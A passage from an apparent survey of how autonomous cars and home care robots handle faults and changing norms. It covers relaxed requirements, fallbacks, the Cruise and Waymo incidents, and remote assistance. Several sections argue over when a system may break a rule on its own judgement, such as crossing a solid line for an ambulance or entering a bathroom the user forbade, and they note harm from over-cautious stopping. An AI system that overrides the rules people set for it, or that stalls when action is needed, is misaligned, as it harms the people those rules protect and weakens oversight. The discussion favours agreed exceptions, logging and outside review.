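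This preparation does not cover a system that creates new ways of working after deployment. Calinescu and colleagues point out that if an agent writes code as it runs, the developers have to apply the rules during deployment as well. They cite work by Partis and others on norm-aware workflow adaptation as a step towards agents that update their behaviour at runtime in response to signals about norms.

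### Meeting a weaker requirement for a time

When no acceptable plan does everything people normally expect, the system can meet a weaker requirement until the fault is repaired. Engineers call this requirement relaxation. The "otherwise" clause in a SLEEC rule is a simple case. The rehabilitation robot should wake a sleeping patient for her meal within five minutes, and if it can't, it should alert a nurse instead.

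RELAX, a language for writing the requirements of self-adaptive systems, lets an engineer replace "shall" with phrases such as "as early as possible" or "as many as possible" where some flexibility is acceptable. The engineer also records which uncertainty makes the flexibility necessary and what the system can monitor to detect it. The phrases are defined in fuzzy logic, so a system can satisfy a relaxed requirement to a degree. This works well for reminders, but a requirement to "show her to as few strangers as possible" would be wrong, because the norm is that no stranger sees her without her agreement.

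The norms of the home robot differ in how much relaxation they tolerate:

| Norm | Normal requirement | Possible relaxation while the camera is out |
|---|---|---|
| Timely reminders | Remind the user of lunch within 10 minutes | Remind her within 30 minutes |
| Watching for falls | Notice a fall within a minute | Ask her every half hour whether she is all right |
| Help in a fire | Call within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm | None, because the call does not need a camera |
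| Consent to video | Ask before a stranger sees her | None |

A norm is a good candidate for relaxation if the robot can make up for the shortfall later, as it can with a late lunch. The fault must also be what prevents the robot from meeting the norm. Otherwise, a broken camera could justify responding slowly to fire alarms, even if the robot doesn't need the camera to respond quickly. A company also cannot relax a legal duty just because a part is late.

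The people the norm protects should also agree to the change, preferably before anything breaks. Asking the user every half hour means 32 questions in a 16-hour day, which she may find worse than the risk of lying on the floor for longer. She might choose a pendant alarm instead, or ask her daughter to ring twice a day. Her consent to video is different because the norm is that she decides, so a robot that stopped asking her would abandon the norm.

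*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* takes a more permissive view. It argues that norms are not hard controls, and that a responsible agent must respect them but also deviate when following them blindly would lead to worse outcomes. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas for the kinds of claim an agent could use to justify a deviation, which are roughly claims about the facts, its own intentions and what is appropriate. People do treat many norms this way. For example, a robot that is meant to be quiet at night should still raise its voice if the kitchen fills with smoke. But an agent that decides for itself when to deviate needs good judgement, and a fault may have damaged the information it relies on. A relaxation that people agreed to in advance depends much less on the agent's judgement. Designers may be able to preview its effects, since *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode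 Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) proposes a way to simulate such agents as they change their mode of behaviour.

Weakening a requirement can create new conflicts, even though the weaker version allows everything that the original allowed. Suppose that the robot must finish vacuuming by 8:30 p.m. and must make no noise after 9:00. These rules are compatible because the robot has to finish before the quiet period begins. Without its camera the robot works slowly, so the company moves the first deadline to 9:30. A robot that has not finished by 9:00 has now broken no rule, but it will have to break one, either by making noise or by leaving the floor dirty. The team should therefore run the rule checker on the relaxed rules too.

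Relaxations also tend to outlast their cause. If an engineer loosens a deadline by hand, somebody has to remember to tighten it after the repair. It is safer to write the relaxation into the rule as an exception, such as "remind her within 10 minutes, unless the camera has failed, in which case within 30". The normal deadline then returns as soon as the camera passes its self-test. The exception can also have an expiry date, so that if the camera is still broken after, say, two weeks, the company has to ask the user again whether she accepts the reduced service.

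The company should also keep measuring the robot against the original 10-minute deadline. If the robot has reminded the user of lunch after 25 minutes every day since the fault, it has missed that deadline every day but has a perfect record against the relaxed one. A manager who sees only the perfect record has no reason to hurry the new camera.

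## Stopping, handing over and breaking a rule

When a system cannot meet even a weaker requirement, it needs to fall back to a reduced mode, stop or hand over to a person. A home robot might put down what it is carrying, stand still and contact the company that runs the service. A driverless car might pull over and contact its operator.

The driving industry calls the state that a car should reach in this way a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. Under the standard, a person must take over a level 3 car when prompted, while a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without help. The definition sets no limit on the stopped car's risk. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith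 writes that he has pushed for such a limit for four years. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane while it waits for remote help, as a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

Many systems are designed to stop and call a person when in doubt. This works if the stopped system is safe, a person is available in time and knows enough to act, and no norm requires the system to carry on.

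### Stopping and pulling over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which getting out of traffic would have been sensible. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and that the company eventually shut down.

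Pulling over is the usual way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the car should have stayed where it was. In other cases staying put is the mistake. The choice depends largely on how long the car will have to wait. Let $r_{\text{lane}}$ be the risk per minute of standing in the lane, $r_{\text{kerb}}$ the risk per minute at the kerb, $m$ the risk of the manoeuvre and $T$ the wait. Pulling over is safer when

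$$m + r_{\text{kerb}}\,T < r_{\text{lane}}\,T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T > \frac{m}{r_{\text{lane}} - r_{\text{kerb}}} .$$

Suppose standing in the lane carries 1.2 units of risk a minute, standing at the kerb carries 0.2, and pulling over carries 3. The car should then pull over if the expected wait is more than three minutes. Now add a 10% chance that someone is under the car, and count dragging that person as 1,000 units. The risk of pulling over rises to 103, so the car should stay where it is for any wait shorter than 103 minutes, which is enough time for somebody to look underneath.

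A car stopped in its lane can endanger people outside it, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it. A risk estimate that includes only collisions will therefore be too low.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

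Some reports of the event exaggerate the number of stalled cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary of the same city hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes from which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo also says that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

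The city's evidence is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed together with the police, fire and emergency departments. It describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a car to make room for further units.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late.
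- A car blocked the street near a working fire at about 5:40 p.m., after the city had sent two messages telling operators to avoid the area.

The car at the substation was in the way nearly three hours before the surge in requests, which Waymo dates to about 5 p.m. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., which prevented new trips but did not clear the streets, and the largest number of incidents came between 6 and 8 p.m.

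Both accounts come from interested parties, since Waymo wants light regulation and the city wants more control. They disagree on how many cars emergency crews moved: Waymo says two and the city says four or more. The city concedes that it often cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Nobody disputes that the ambulance was delayed, which is enough to show that a stationary car can be dangerous.

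### Why help came late

The number of helpers a fleet needs depends on how often its cars request help. If each of 1,000 cars needs a 30-second check every 10 minutes, the checks take 500 minutes of work in each 10-minute period and keep 50 people busy. If each car needs one every two minutes, they keep 250 people busy. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company still has only 50 helpers.

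| Time between checks | Requests per minute | People busy | Wait per request with 50 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 50 | none, if requests arrive evenly |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 250 | 8 minutes |

Fifty people can answer 100 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer at most once every 10 minutes. In the last row, a car drives for a minute and a half, waits for eight minutes and spends half a minute on the check, so about 800 cars are standing in the queue at any moment.

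Requests never arrive quite evenly, so a sensible company would employ a few more people than the average requires. If requests came at random, 60 people, ten more than the average requires, would answer about nine in ten immediately. But those ten extra people cover only random variation. In a power cut, requests rise together because they have the same cause, and the company couldn't afford enough extra staff to cover a fivefold rise.

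Waymo had fewer agents per car than in this example. In a post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If each check took 30 seconds, they could check each car about once every 21 minutes.

The published figures do not quite fit the obvious explanation for the backlog, which is that Waymo had too few staff. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the work would have taken 58 hours, enough to occupy ten people for the six hours before Waymo suspended its service. It would have occupied 58 people, close to the whole staff, only if every check had fallen in the last hour. The checks probably took much longer than 30 seconds, or cars sent repeat requests because the first answer had gone out of date before they found a gap in the traffic.

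Smith suggests poor queue management as another cause. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the company answers requests in the order they arrive, it may spend its time on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. It would do better to answer the car at the head of a jam first. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, also blamed management rather than software, calling the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025).

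CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports instead that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. It quotes Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, who said the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. Waymo's own accounts mention only the backlog. The disagreement matters because extra staff cannot help a car that has no signal. A fleet needs a fallback that works without a connection, such as parking at the next legal space once a reply from staff is overdue.

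Waymo told the commission that staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and that they can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. At the hearing, its representatives also described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. Marking the region is the most promising of these measures because it reduces the number of requests. In the example above, moving from a check every two minutes to one every ten saves the work of 200 people. The drawback is that more cars cross without a human check, and Waymo's filing does not include an error rate for such crossings.

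Waymo's representatives declined to tell supervisors how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. The repairs are therefore hard to judge from outside, and later events give only rough evidence. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that the crowds had also brought a huge number of private cars. Uber, which blamed Waymo, also competes with it for passengers. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of incidents, Waymo reduced its fleet before a forecast storm and then paused the service. Two cars still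 stopped on the streets, one of them in a flooded junction. A company can't reduce its fleet in advance of an event that isn't forecast, such as a substation fire.

### What the helper knows and can do

A person who answers in time may still be unable to help. Waymo's remote agents give advice and do not steer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a separate response team in the United States could move a stopped car. San Francisco's fire department says that when a car is in its crews' way, they try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls to a firefighter, who drives it away. Each step takes time away from the emergency. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) concluded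 that eye contact, gestures and conversation with a human driver were much faster.

Published evidence on how quickly stops are resolved is poor, because companies rarely disclose it. The 2023 presentation reports unexpected stops that lasted from minutes to hours and notes that Cruise did not disclose durations. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, cites an estimate by the robotics professor Missy Cummings that each hold-up takes about 20 minutes to resolve. During the power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on one call, most of it on hold. Five calls during an incident in June 2025 had already taken 38 minutes without an effective response.

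The dispatchers were busy as well, with 3,978 emergency calls on 20 December, about 40% more than on an average day. A system that hands over relies on the people outside it working normally, but a disruption often affects them too. The power cut that darkened the signals also hit Waymo's depots, and Waymo had begun to recall cars at about 3 p.m. for that reason.

The quality of remote help is harder to measure. Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators in 2026 about their remote assistance and found that the delay on the link between car and helper varied between companies. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's office writes that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Ideally a car would reject bad advice and accept good advice, even to do something it would not have done on its own. If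 it can't tell them apart, the company has to choose between a helper who can cause an accident and one who can't free a stuck car. Smith raises the possibility that the second problem occurred during the power cut, with the cars refusing everything the helpers suggested.

The helper may also lack information it needs. On 20 December the fire department knew which streets its engines needed, but the remote agents saw mainly what the cars' sensors recorded. The city asked Waymo to feed the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing. California has since changed its rules. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a requirement to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and a power for local officials to clear an area electronically.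 Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026. The electronic messages may prove more useful than the response requirement, because a car may not move as soon as a call is answered.

### When standing still breaks a norm

The home robot gives the clearest example of a norm that forbids stopping. Suppose the user falls and hits her head just as the robot's laser scanner fails. The robot stops its wheels and arm, stands beside her and sends a request to a remote operator. A safety engineer who looked only at the robot would be satisfied, because it can no longer run into her or drop anything on her.

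The user does not answer the robot, so the repaired fall rule requires a call to emergency support within four minutes. If the company has as few operators as in the last row of the table, the request waits eight minutes, and the robot breaks the rule by following its fallback exactly. Even then, the operator may not be able to help quickly, because the user never agreed to video and the operator cannot see her.

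Three changes to the design would avoid this. The robot should stop only the functions that the fault affects, and a broken laser scanner does not affect its voice or telephone. The handover should have a deadline. If placing the call takes half a minute, the robot can wait for the operator until minute three and a half and must then call by itself. Finally, if she refused a call while lucid, the robot should tell the operator that she did, when she said it and whether anything has happened since. Otherwise he will know only that she has fallen and is not answering, and will send an ambulance she has refused.

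Where a robot stops matters as well as when. A robot that halts in the bathroom doorway keeps the paramedics out, and one that freezes while supporting her arm holds her there. The designer should therefore choose in advance where and in what posture the robot may stop during each task and, when the equipment is already faulty, avoid tasks that have no acceptable stopping point.

### Crossing a solid line

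In all these cases a system did harm by obeying its own cautious rules, so perhaps a system should sometimes break a rule on purpose. Suppose a driverless car is waiting in a single lane when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The car can let the ambulance pass only by crossing a solid line into the empty oncoming lane.

*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* gives grounds that could justify such a breach. A car might break a rule to protect its passengers, to serve their values, to serve the public, or to protest against the rule itself. In an example close to this case, an ordinary driverless car blocks a vehicle that is about to merge, to keep it from obstructing an ambulance, although an ordinary car has no authority to block anyone. Applied to the solid line, the three kinds of claim that the paper takes from Habermas concern whether an ambulance really needed the space,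 whether the software believed so at the time, and whether crossing was wise in the traffic at that moment.

Courts have long accepted some such breaches. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family tied its boat to a private dock in a storm, and the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified this, so it was not trespass. The paper also takes a limit from negligence law, under which nobody can have a duty to break a rule unless the harm from obeying it is foreseeable and closely connected to the rule. An ambulance stuck behind the car meets that condition, but a vague belief that faster traffic is good for the city does not.

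The case for letting the car cross the line is that the line exists to prevent collisions, and no traffic is coming. Obeying it here serves no purpose, and the patient may die as a result. Most human drivers would cross, and most police officers would want them to. A rulebook cannot list every such situation, and if the car refuses, the person harmed is outside it and had no part in its design.

The case against letting cars break traffic rules for an ambulance is partly about scale. A misjudged siren is a single mistake for a human driver, but the same fault in a fleet repeats wherever the situation recurs. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If they wrongly concluded once every 100,000 miles that an ambulance needed them to cross a line, they would make about 40 needless crossings a week, some of them in front of oncoming traffic. People could also exploit the exception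 by playing a recorded siren. And companies have a motive to stretch it, because their customers like to arrive early. Tesla once announced an "assertive" mode in which its cars might roll through stop signs.

The case for the car's discretion is even weaker when it has a fault, because it would have to judge the ambulance, the gap and the oncoming lane with the same sensors that may have caused the difficulty. A remote worker could approve the crossing, but on 20 December the approval might have arrived long after the ambulance had found another way.

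It is better to write most such breaches into the rules as exceptions before the car meets them. Regulators, emergency services and the company could agree that a car may cross a solid line for an emergency vehicle if it has detected both the siren and the lights, sees that the oncoming lane is clear for a stated distance, and moves at walking pace. Crossing the line would then comply with the rule. In situations nobody foresaw, the car should break a rule only if the breach is brief and easy to reverse, and never if the rule protects a person from irreversible harm. This limit would let a car mount an empty kerb, but not send its passenger's video to a stranger just because it seemed useful.

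Discretion raises a further question, whether the car may break the rule or must. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by giving each reason two weights. One measures how strongly it supports an option, the other how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option $a$ is acceptable compared with $b$ if the support for $a$ is at least as great as the weight against it:

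$$JW(a \parallel b) \ge RW(b \parallel a) .$$

An action $a$ is required over an alternative $b$ if the weight against $b$ exceeds the support for $b$, that is, if $RW(a \parallel b) > JW(b \parallel a)$. Suppose a car can cross or stay. The reasons for crossing support it with a weight of 6 and count against staying with a weight of 4. The reasons for staying support it with 5 and count against crossing with 3. The car may do either, because each option has at least as much support as weight against it. If the weight against staying rises to 7 because an ambulance has no other route, the car must cross. The method makes the structure of the choice clear, but a person still has to set the weights, and Slavkovik and colleagues worked through examples without testing it on a running system.

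### Recording a justified breach

If a company allows breaches, somebody has to check afterwards whether they were justified. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure for this. They distinguish four kinds of deliberate breach, which call for different responses.

| Kind of breach | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner | A penalty and an audit of how well breaches are detected |
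| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | The breach stays on record, the penalty is waived or reduced |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images to get the ban changed | A penalty, and a note that the rule may need reform |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | A penalty, and no influence on reform |

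The software first determines which rules applied and whether the system broke one. It waives the penalty only if the system offered a justification, the justification fits the evidence, and the policy allows a waiver for that kind of breach. Accidental breaches go to a separate process with milder responses. Any other breach counts as a direct violation, so a company gains nothing by leaving the reason blank.

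The procedure's most useful feature is that a waived breach stays on record as a breach. If justified crossings were recorded as normal driving, nobody could count them, and the counts show where a rule needs changing. Thirty justified crossings in a year at one junction suggest that the road markings there are wrong, and the city can repaint them. Koopman makes a similar point about the traffic citations that California police can now issue to operators of driverless cars. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he says that a fine of several hundred dollars hardly matters to a large company, but he sees some merit in the argument that keeping score is enough.

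The score is meaningful only if the log includes the occasions when the car obeyed the rule. If the log contains only 30 crossings for ambulances, nobody can tell whether the cars also stayed behind the line 300 times while an ambulance waited, which would suggest that the exception is too narrow. The company should therefore log every case in which the software detected an emergency vehicle behind the car, and what the car then did. It should also save the reason at the time, because a justification that someone writes later, perhaps with a language model's help, may be plausible without being the reason the car acted.

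The company alone should not judge whether a breach was justified. Slavkovik and colleagues assume an institution that makes no mistakes and leave appeals for later work, but in practice the operator holds the logs and has an interest in finding its own breaches justified. In the dispute over the power cut, Waymo voluntarily published its count of stops without giving up its claim that such data are confidential. San Francisco still cannot see how long each stop lasted or where it happened, and has asked the state to make the number, duration and location of stops public. An outside reviewer would need at least those details, plus the sensor data from the minute before a breach, to decide whether it was justified. The sensor data may show a passenger having a seizure, so the reviewer should see them but the public should see only the count.

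Records of a home robot's breaches belong first to the person whose norms it broke. Suppose a user has told her robot never to enter the bathroom. One night it detects a heavy thud behind the door and gets no answer to three questions. It opens the door, without sending any video, and finds that a shelf has fallen while she slept in the next room. The next morning the robot should tell her that it went in and why. She might let it go in after a thud in future, or tell it to ring her daughter instead.

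## Norms that differ between people or change over time

A user changes one of her robot's norms when she tells it to ring her daughter after a thud in the bathroom, instead of opening the door. Nothing has failed, so the robot has nothing to repair and only has to stop doing what was correct the night before. Designers face related problems when, before anyone has used a robot, stakeholders disagree about how it should behave, and when a robot that suits one household moves to another.

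### Disagreement, variation and change

Stakeholders disagree when they want incompatible things from the same system. For example, a daughter may want to be told whenever her mother falls, while her mother doesn't want her told at all. Norms vary when people want different things from separate copies of a system. If one user likes her robot to use her first name and another finds that rude, each robot can do what its own user prefers. Norms change when the same people, or their law, start to require something new, as when a country bans turning on a red light or a user withdraws her consent to a camera.

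After a disruption, the usual aim is to restore what the system did before. When norms differ or change, the old behaviour is itself the fault, so restoring it would not help. A resilience curve would probably show no dip, because the robot still completes its tasks on time.

A robot can confuse a change in a user's norms with a user error because it observes only behaviour. Suppose a user who has always eaten at noon ignores her lunch reminders for a month. She may be forgetful, ill, or fasting for Ramadan. If the robot assumes she is forgetting, it will keep repeating the reminder and may report the missed meals to her doctor.

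The opposite confusion is to take an accident for a decision. Suppose a coat hangs over the robot's camera one evening. Assume that the user covers the camera by accident on one evening in ten, that she would cover it on nine evenings in ten if she wanted privacy, and that there was a 5% chance beforehand that she did. After $n$ covered evenings in a row, the odds that she wants privacy are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 9^{\,n},$$

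which gives a probability of 32% after one evening, 81% after two and 97% after three. The calculation fails if the coat peg is next to the camera, because the same accident will then recur every evening. Asking her on the second evening whether she wants the camera off is cheaper than either mistake.

Models that learn from traffic have a similar weakness. If a city bans turning on red and 40% of drivers ignore the ban, a shift detector may well pick up the new pattern. Retraining on the new data would teach the car that turning on red is still fairly normal.

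### Rules that follow the place and expectations that follow the person

A car can use its location to look up most legal norms. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason about driving in different countries, defines 13 kinds of traffic situation in which national codes differ. The difference may be in whether a manoeuvre is legal (turning on red), how strictly people observe a rule (pedestrian crossings) or how roads are laid out (lanes that run against the traffic). The benchmark records each country's rule and the action the car should take.

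Informal customs are harder to accommodate because some are unsafe. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several experts wanted automated vehicles to adapt to local practices, such as who customarily yields, but warned against copying unsafe habits. One way to decide which practices to adopt is to ask whether the people they put at risk would accept them. Drivers in some places flash their headlights to let others go first, and everyone there benefits if a car understands the signal. Where drivers habitually ignore pedestrians at crossings, the pedestrians have not agreed to the risk.

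For personal expectations, nationality is a weak guide. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Each saw a picture of a cleaning robot and rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would accept such robots in their city. The German average was 5.74 and the Japanese average 5.44, with standard deviations of 1.52 and 1.25. The gap is small compared with the spread within each country:

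$$d = \frac{5.74 - 5.44}{\sqrt{(1.52^2 + 1.25^2)/2}} \approx 0.22 .$$

If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen German would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 56% of the time. The study also compared the countries on 21 measures, so a barely significant difference (p = 0.045) could be due to chance.

Other differences were clearer. Japanese respondents felt more emotionally threatened by the robot (3.19 against 2.38). Acceptance was linked to usefulness, interest and a lack of anger in Germany, and to trust, surprise and a lack of fear in Japan. The perceived views of society mattered equally in both countries. Zeng and colleagues call these links causal, but they inferred them statistically from a single survey, without changing any factor to see whether acceptance changed too.

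Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. Caregivers in all three countries were generally positive, more so about logistics and heavy work than about tasks that need close personal contact. They shared many ethical concerns but interpreted and ranked them differently. The Americans answered in English and the others in Spanish, so language may explain some of the difference. Patients might also rank the concerns differently from caregivers.

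Londoño and colleagues cite one study in which individual cultural values predicted people's social inclusion of robots better than nationality did, and another in which American and Chinese participants differed over how autonomous a robot should be. These findings are compatible because national averages can differ while individuals differ more. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed the largest recent survey, with answers from 18,603 people in 17 countries, to find what shapes their intention to use level 3 cars. Intention to use is different from agreement on norms, since someone can intend to use such a car and still object to how it behaves around cyclists.

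A company can set a robot's legal norms by country, but a default for privacy or forms of address based on a user's nationality would be wrong for many users. The robot should ask users for their preferences on these during its first days in the home.

### Empathy across countries

To follow empathetic norms, some systems try to detect a person's feelings. In June 2024 IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7014, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, which gives guidance on developing, deploying and decommissioning systems that emulate aspects of human empathy. The IEEE working group's definition covers any system that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states, so it would include a home robot that infers distress from a user's heart rate. The group's stated purpose is to help people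 flourish and to protect them from bias, abuse and exploitation.

The international work around the standard comes from AEGIS, a project led by Andrew McStay of Bangor University. RAi UK reports that the project expanded from Britain and Japan to Indonesia and Tanzania, including Zanzibar, and found important variations in how societies interpret empathy in AI, though RAi UK's summary gives no examples. Bland (2024), in *Ecological Empathy in the East and West*, describes two all-day workshops the project held in Tokyo with people from many disciplines. IEEE's *Ethics and Empathy-Based Human-AI Partnering* gives the workshops' main recommendations, which include distinguishing strong from weak empathy and examining one's own ethical assumptions about technology. Such workshops can show which questions standard writers have overlooked, but not how common a view is in Japan.

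Roughly, weak empathy means recognising a feeling and responding suitably, while strong empathy also involves sharing the feeling or caring about the person. A robot that speaks slowly to a frightened woman shows the weak kind. If it tells her "I was so worried about you", it claims the strong kind. Some users would find that comforting and others dishonest. *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024) introduced a follow-up standard for general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner. McStay, who chaired the work, now lists it as IEEE 7014.1-2026.

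Cultural differences can also make an empathetic exception harmful. The curtain rule that Assadi and Inverardi use lets high distress override modesty, so the robot would open the curtains for a very distressed user even if she were undressed. A woman whose faith strongly values modesty may be far more upset afterwards, when she learns that the neighbours could see her. The robot should ask her about this exception when she is calm.

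### Settling a disagreement

Stakeholders can agree on a ranking of norms in advance. Rakow (2025), in *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles*, recommends this for traffic, with developers looking for value conflicts and refining the ranking during design. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, work through a hypothetical case in which a care robot reminds a user to take her medicine and she refuses, so that respect for her autonomy conflicts with preventing harm.

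Townsend and colleagues use a decision ladder, a diagram that breaks a decision into steps. On the way up, the robot notices that the medicine is due, reminds the user, registers her refusal and identifies whether the medicine is critical. The step at the top is deciding which goal has priority. Townsend and colleagues ask people such as doctors, carers and patients to make this choice beforehand, as if they did not know which person in the situation they would be, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. On the way down, the robot carries out the tasks that follow from the decision.

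Townsend and colleagues give the resulting SLEEC rules both in words and in the rule language, but the two versions do not match.

| Refused medicine | Rule in words | Rule in the rule language |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
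| Critical, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support at any time within 2 hours |
| Not critical | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, count has reached 10 | Call support and reset the count | Call support and reset the count |

A patient who approved the rules as stated in words would expect two hours to reconsider an antibiotic, but the robot could act at once. The coded rule would also let the robot give her a vitamin she has refused, because it only requires the robot to count the refusal.

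The study had no participants. It shows that a ladder can lead from a conflict to a set of rules, but it does not test how doctors or patients would rank the two goals. Townsend and colleagues leave the interviews for later work. Their example ranking is also open to dispute, because the robot gives critical medicine despite a refusal and no measure records whether the user understands what she is refusing. In England, forcing medicine on an adult with the capacity to refuse it would normally be unlawful. Townsend and colleagues do note that real cases might require an assessment of the user's emotional or cognitive state.

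Rawls's veil of ignorance may not support a fixed ranking. Someone who doesn't know whether she will fear hospital more than death, or death more than hospital, has good reason to choose a rule that lets each user decide.

The robot can instead ask the affected person at the time. This works if she is awake, the norm mainly protects her and there is time for an answer. Frequent questions become a burden, and prediction can replace some of them. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) presents a model for conflicts over sharing a person's location, which chooses whichever commitment best supports the user's values. In a study with 396 people, information about users' values and the type and recency of commitments improved predictions of what users wanted. Such a prediction is a reasonable default until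 somebody has asked the user, but it should never override her answer.

If neither a ranking nor a question resolves the dispute, the team can cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good result. But without a robot, the user may lie on the floor for longer, and cancelling gives a veto to whoever prefers things as they are. Before cancelling, the team should try removing only the disputed function, since a robot that sends no reports to relatives can still help cook the pasta.

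### Changing a norm while the system runs

A new law usually takes effect on a known date, so an operator can prepare the change, test it and then update a whole fleet. But a user can withdraw consent without notice, and that change applies immediately and only to that user. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a robot that accepted spoken consent to its camera can't require the user to fill in a website form to withdraw it.

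A norm may also change in the middle of a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a system that is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect and forbids the tracking. Stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring her. The controller can satisfy neither requirement and blocks. A rule checker found this conflict at design time, so a team can write a rule for the transition. The sensible rule is to stop tracking immediately, tell the patient that nobody is monitoring her, and offer to call a nurse or guide her back inside.

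The system in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) updates its record of a user's norms from what she tells it and plans accordingly. It answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every conflict between norms that the test design allowed. However, the dialogues used restricted language, and the comparison was with random guessing among five answers, a very weak baseline. The test supports the logic of the updates, but gives little evidence of how the system would handle a remark like "not in here, love, not while Jean's round". A robot would have to work out which room the user means, who Jean is and when the exception ends. It would also need to know whose instructions to follow, since Jean may tell it something different.

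### Should users be able to adjust the norms?

The case for letting users adjust a home robot's norms can be set out in steps:

1. Some of the robot's norms exist to protect only the user.
2. Users differ in how much they value what those norms protect, and a designer can't know a particular user's priorities in advance.
3. The user is the best judge of her own priorities.
4. A person may relax or tighten a protection that exists only for her.
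5. Therefore the robot should let her adjust these norms.

There is good evidence that norms differ between individuals, since even a comparison of two distant countries found most of the variation within each country. But some norms that seem to concern only the user also affect other people. A camera in the living room also films the cleaner and the grandchildren, and the user can't consent on their behalf. A robot that calls an ambulance after every stumble takes crews away from other patients.

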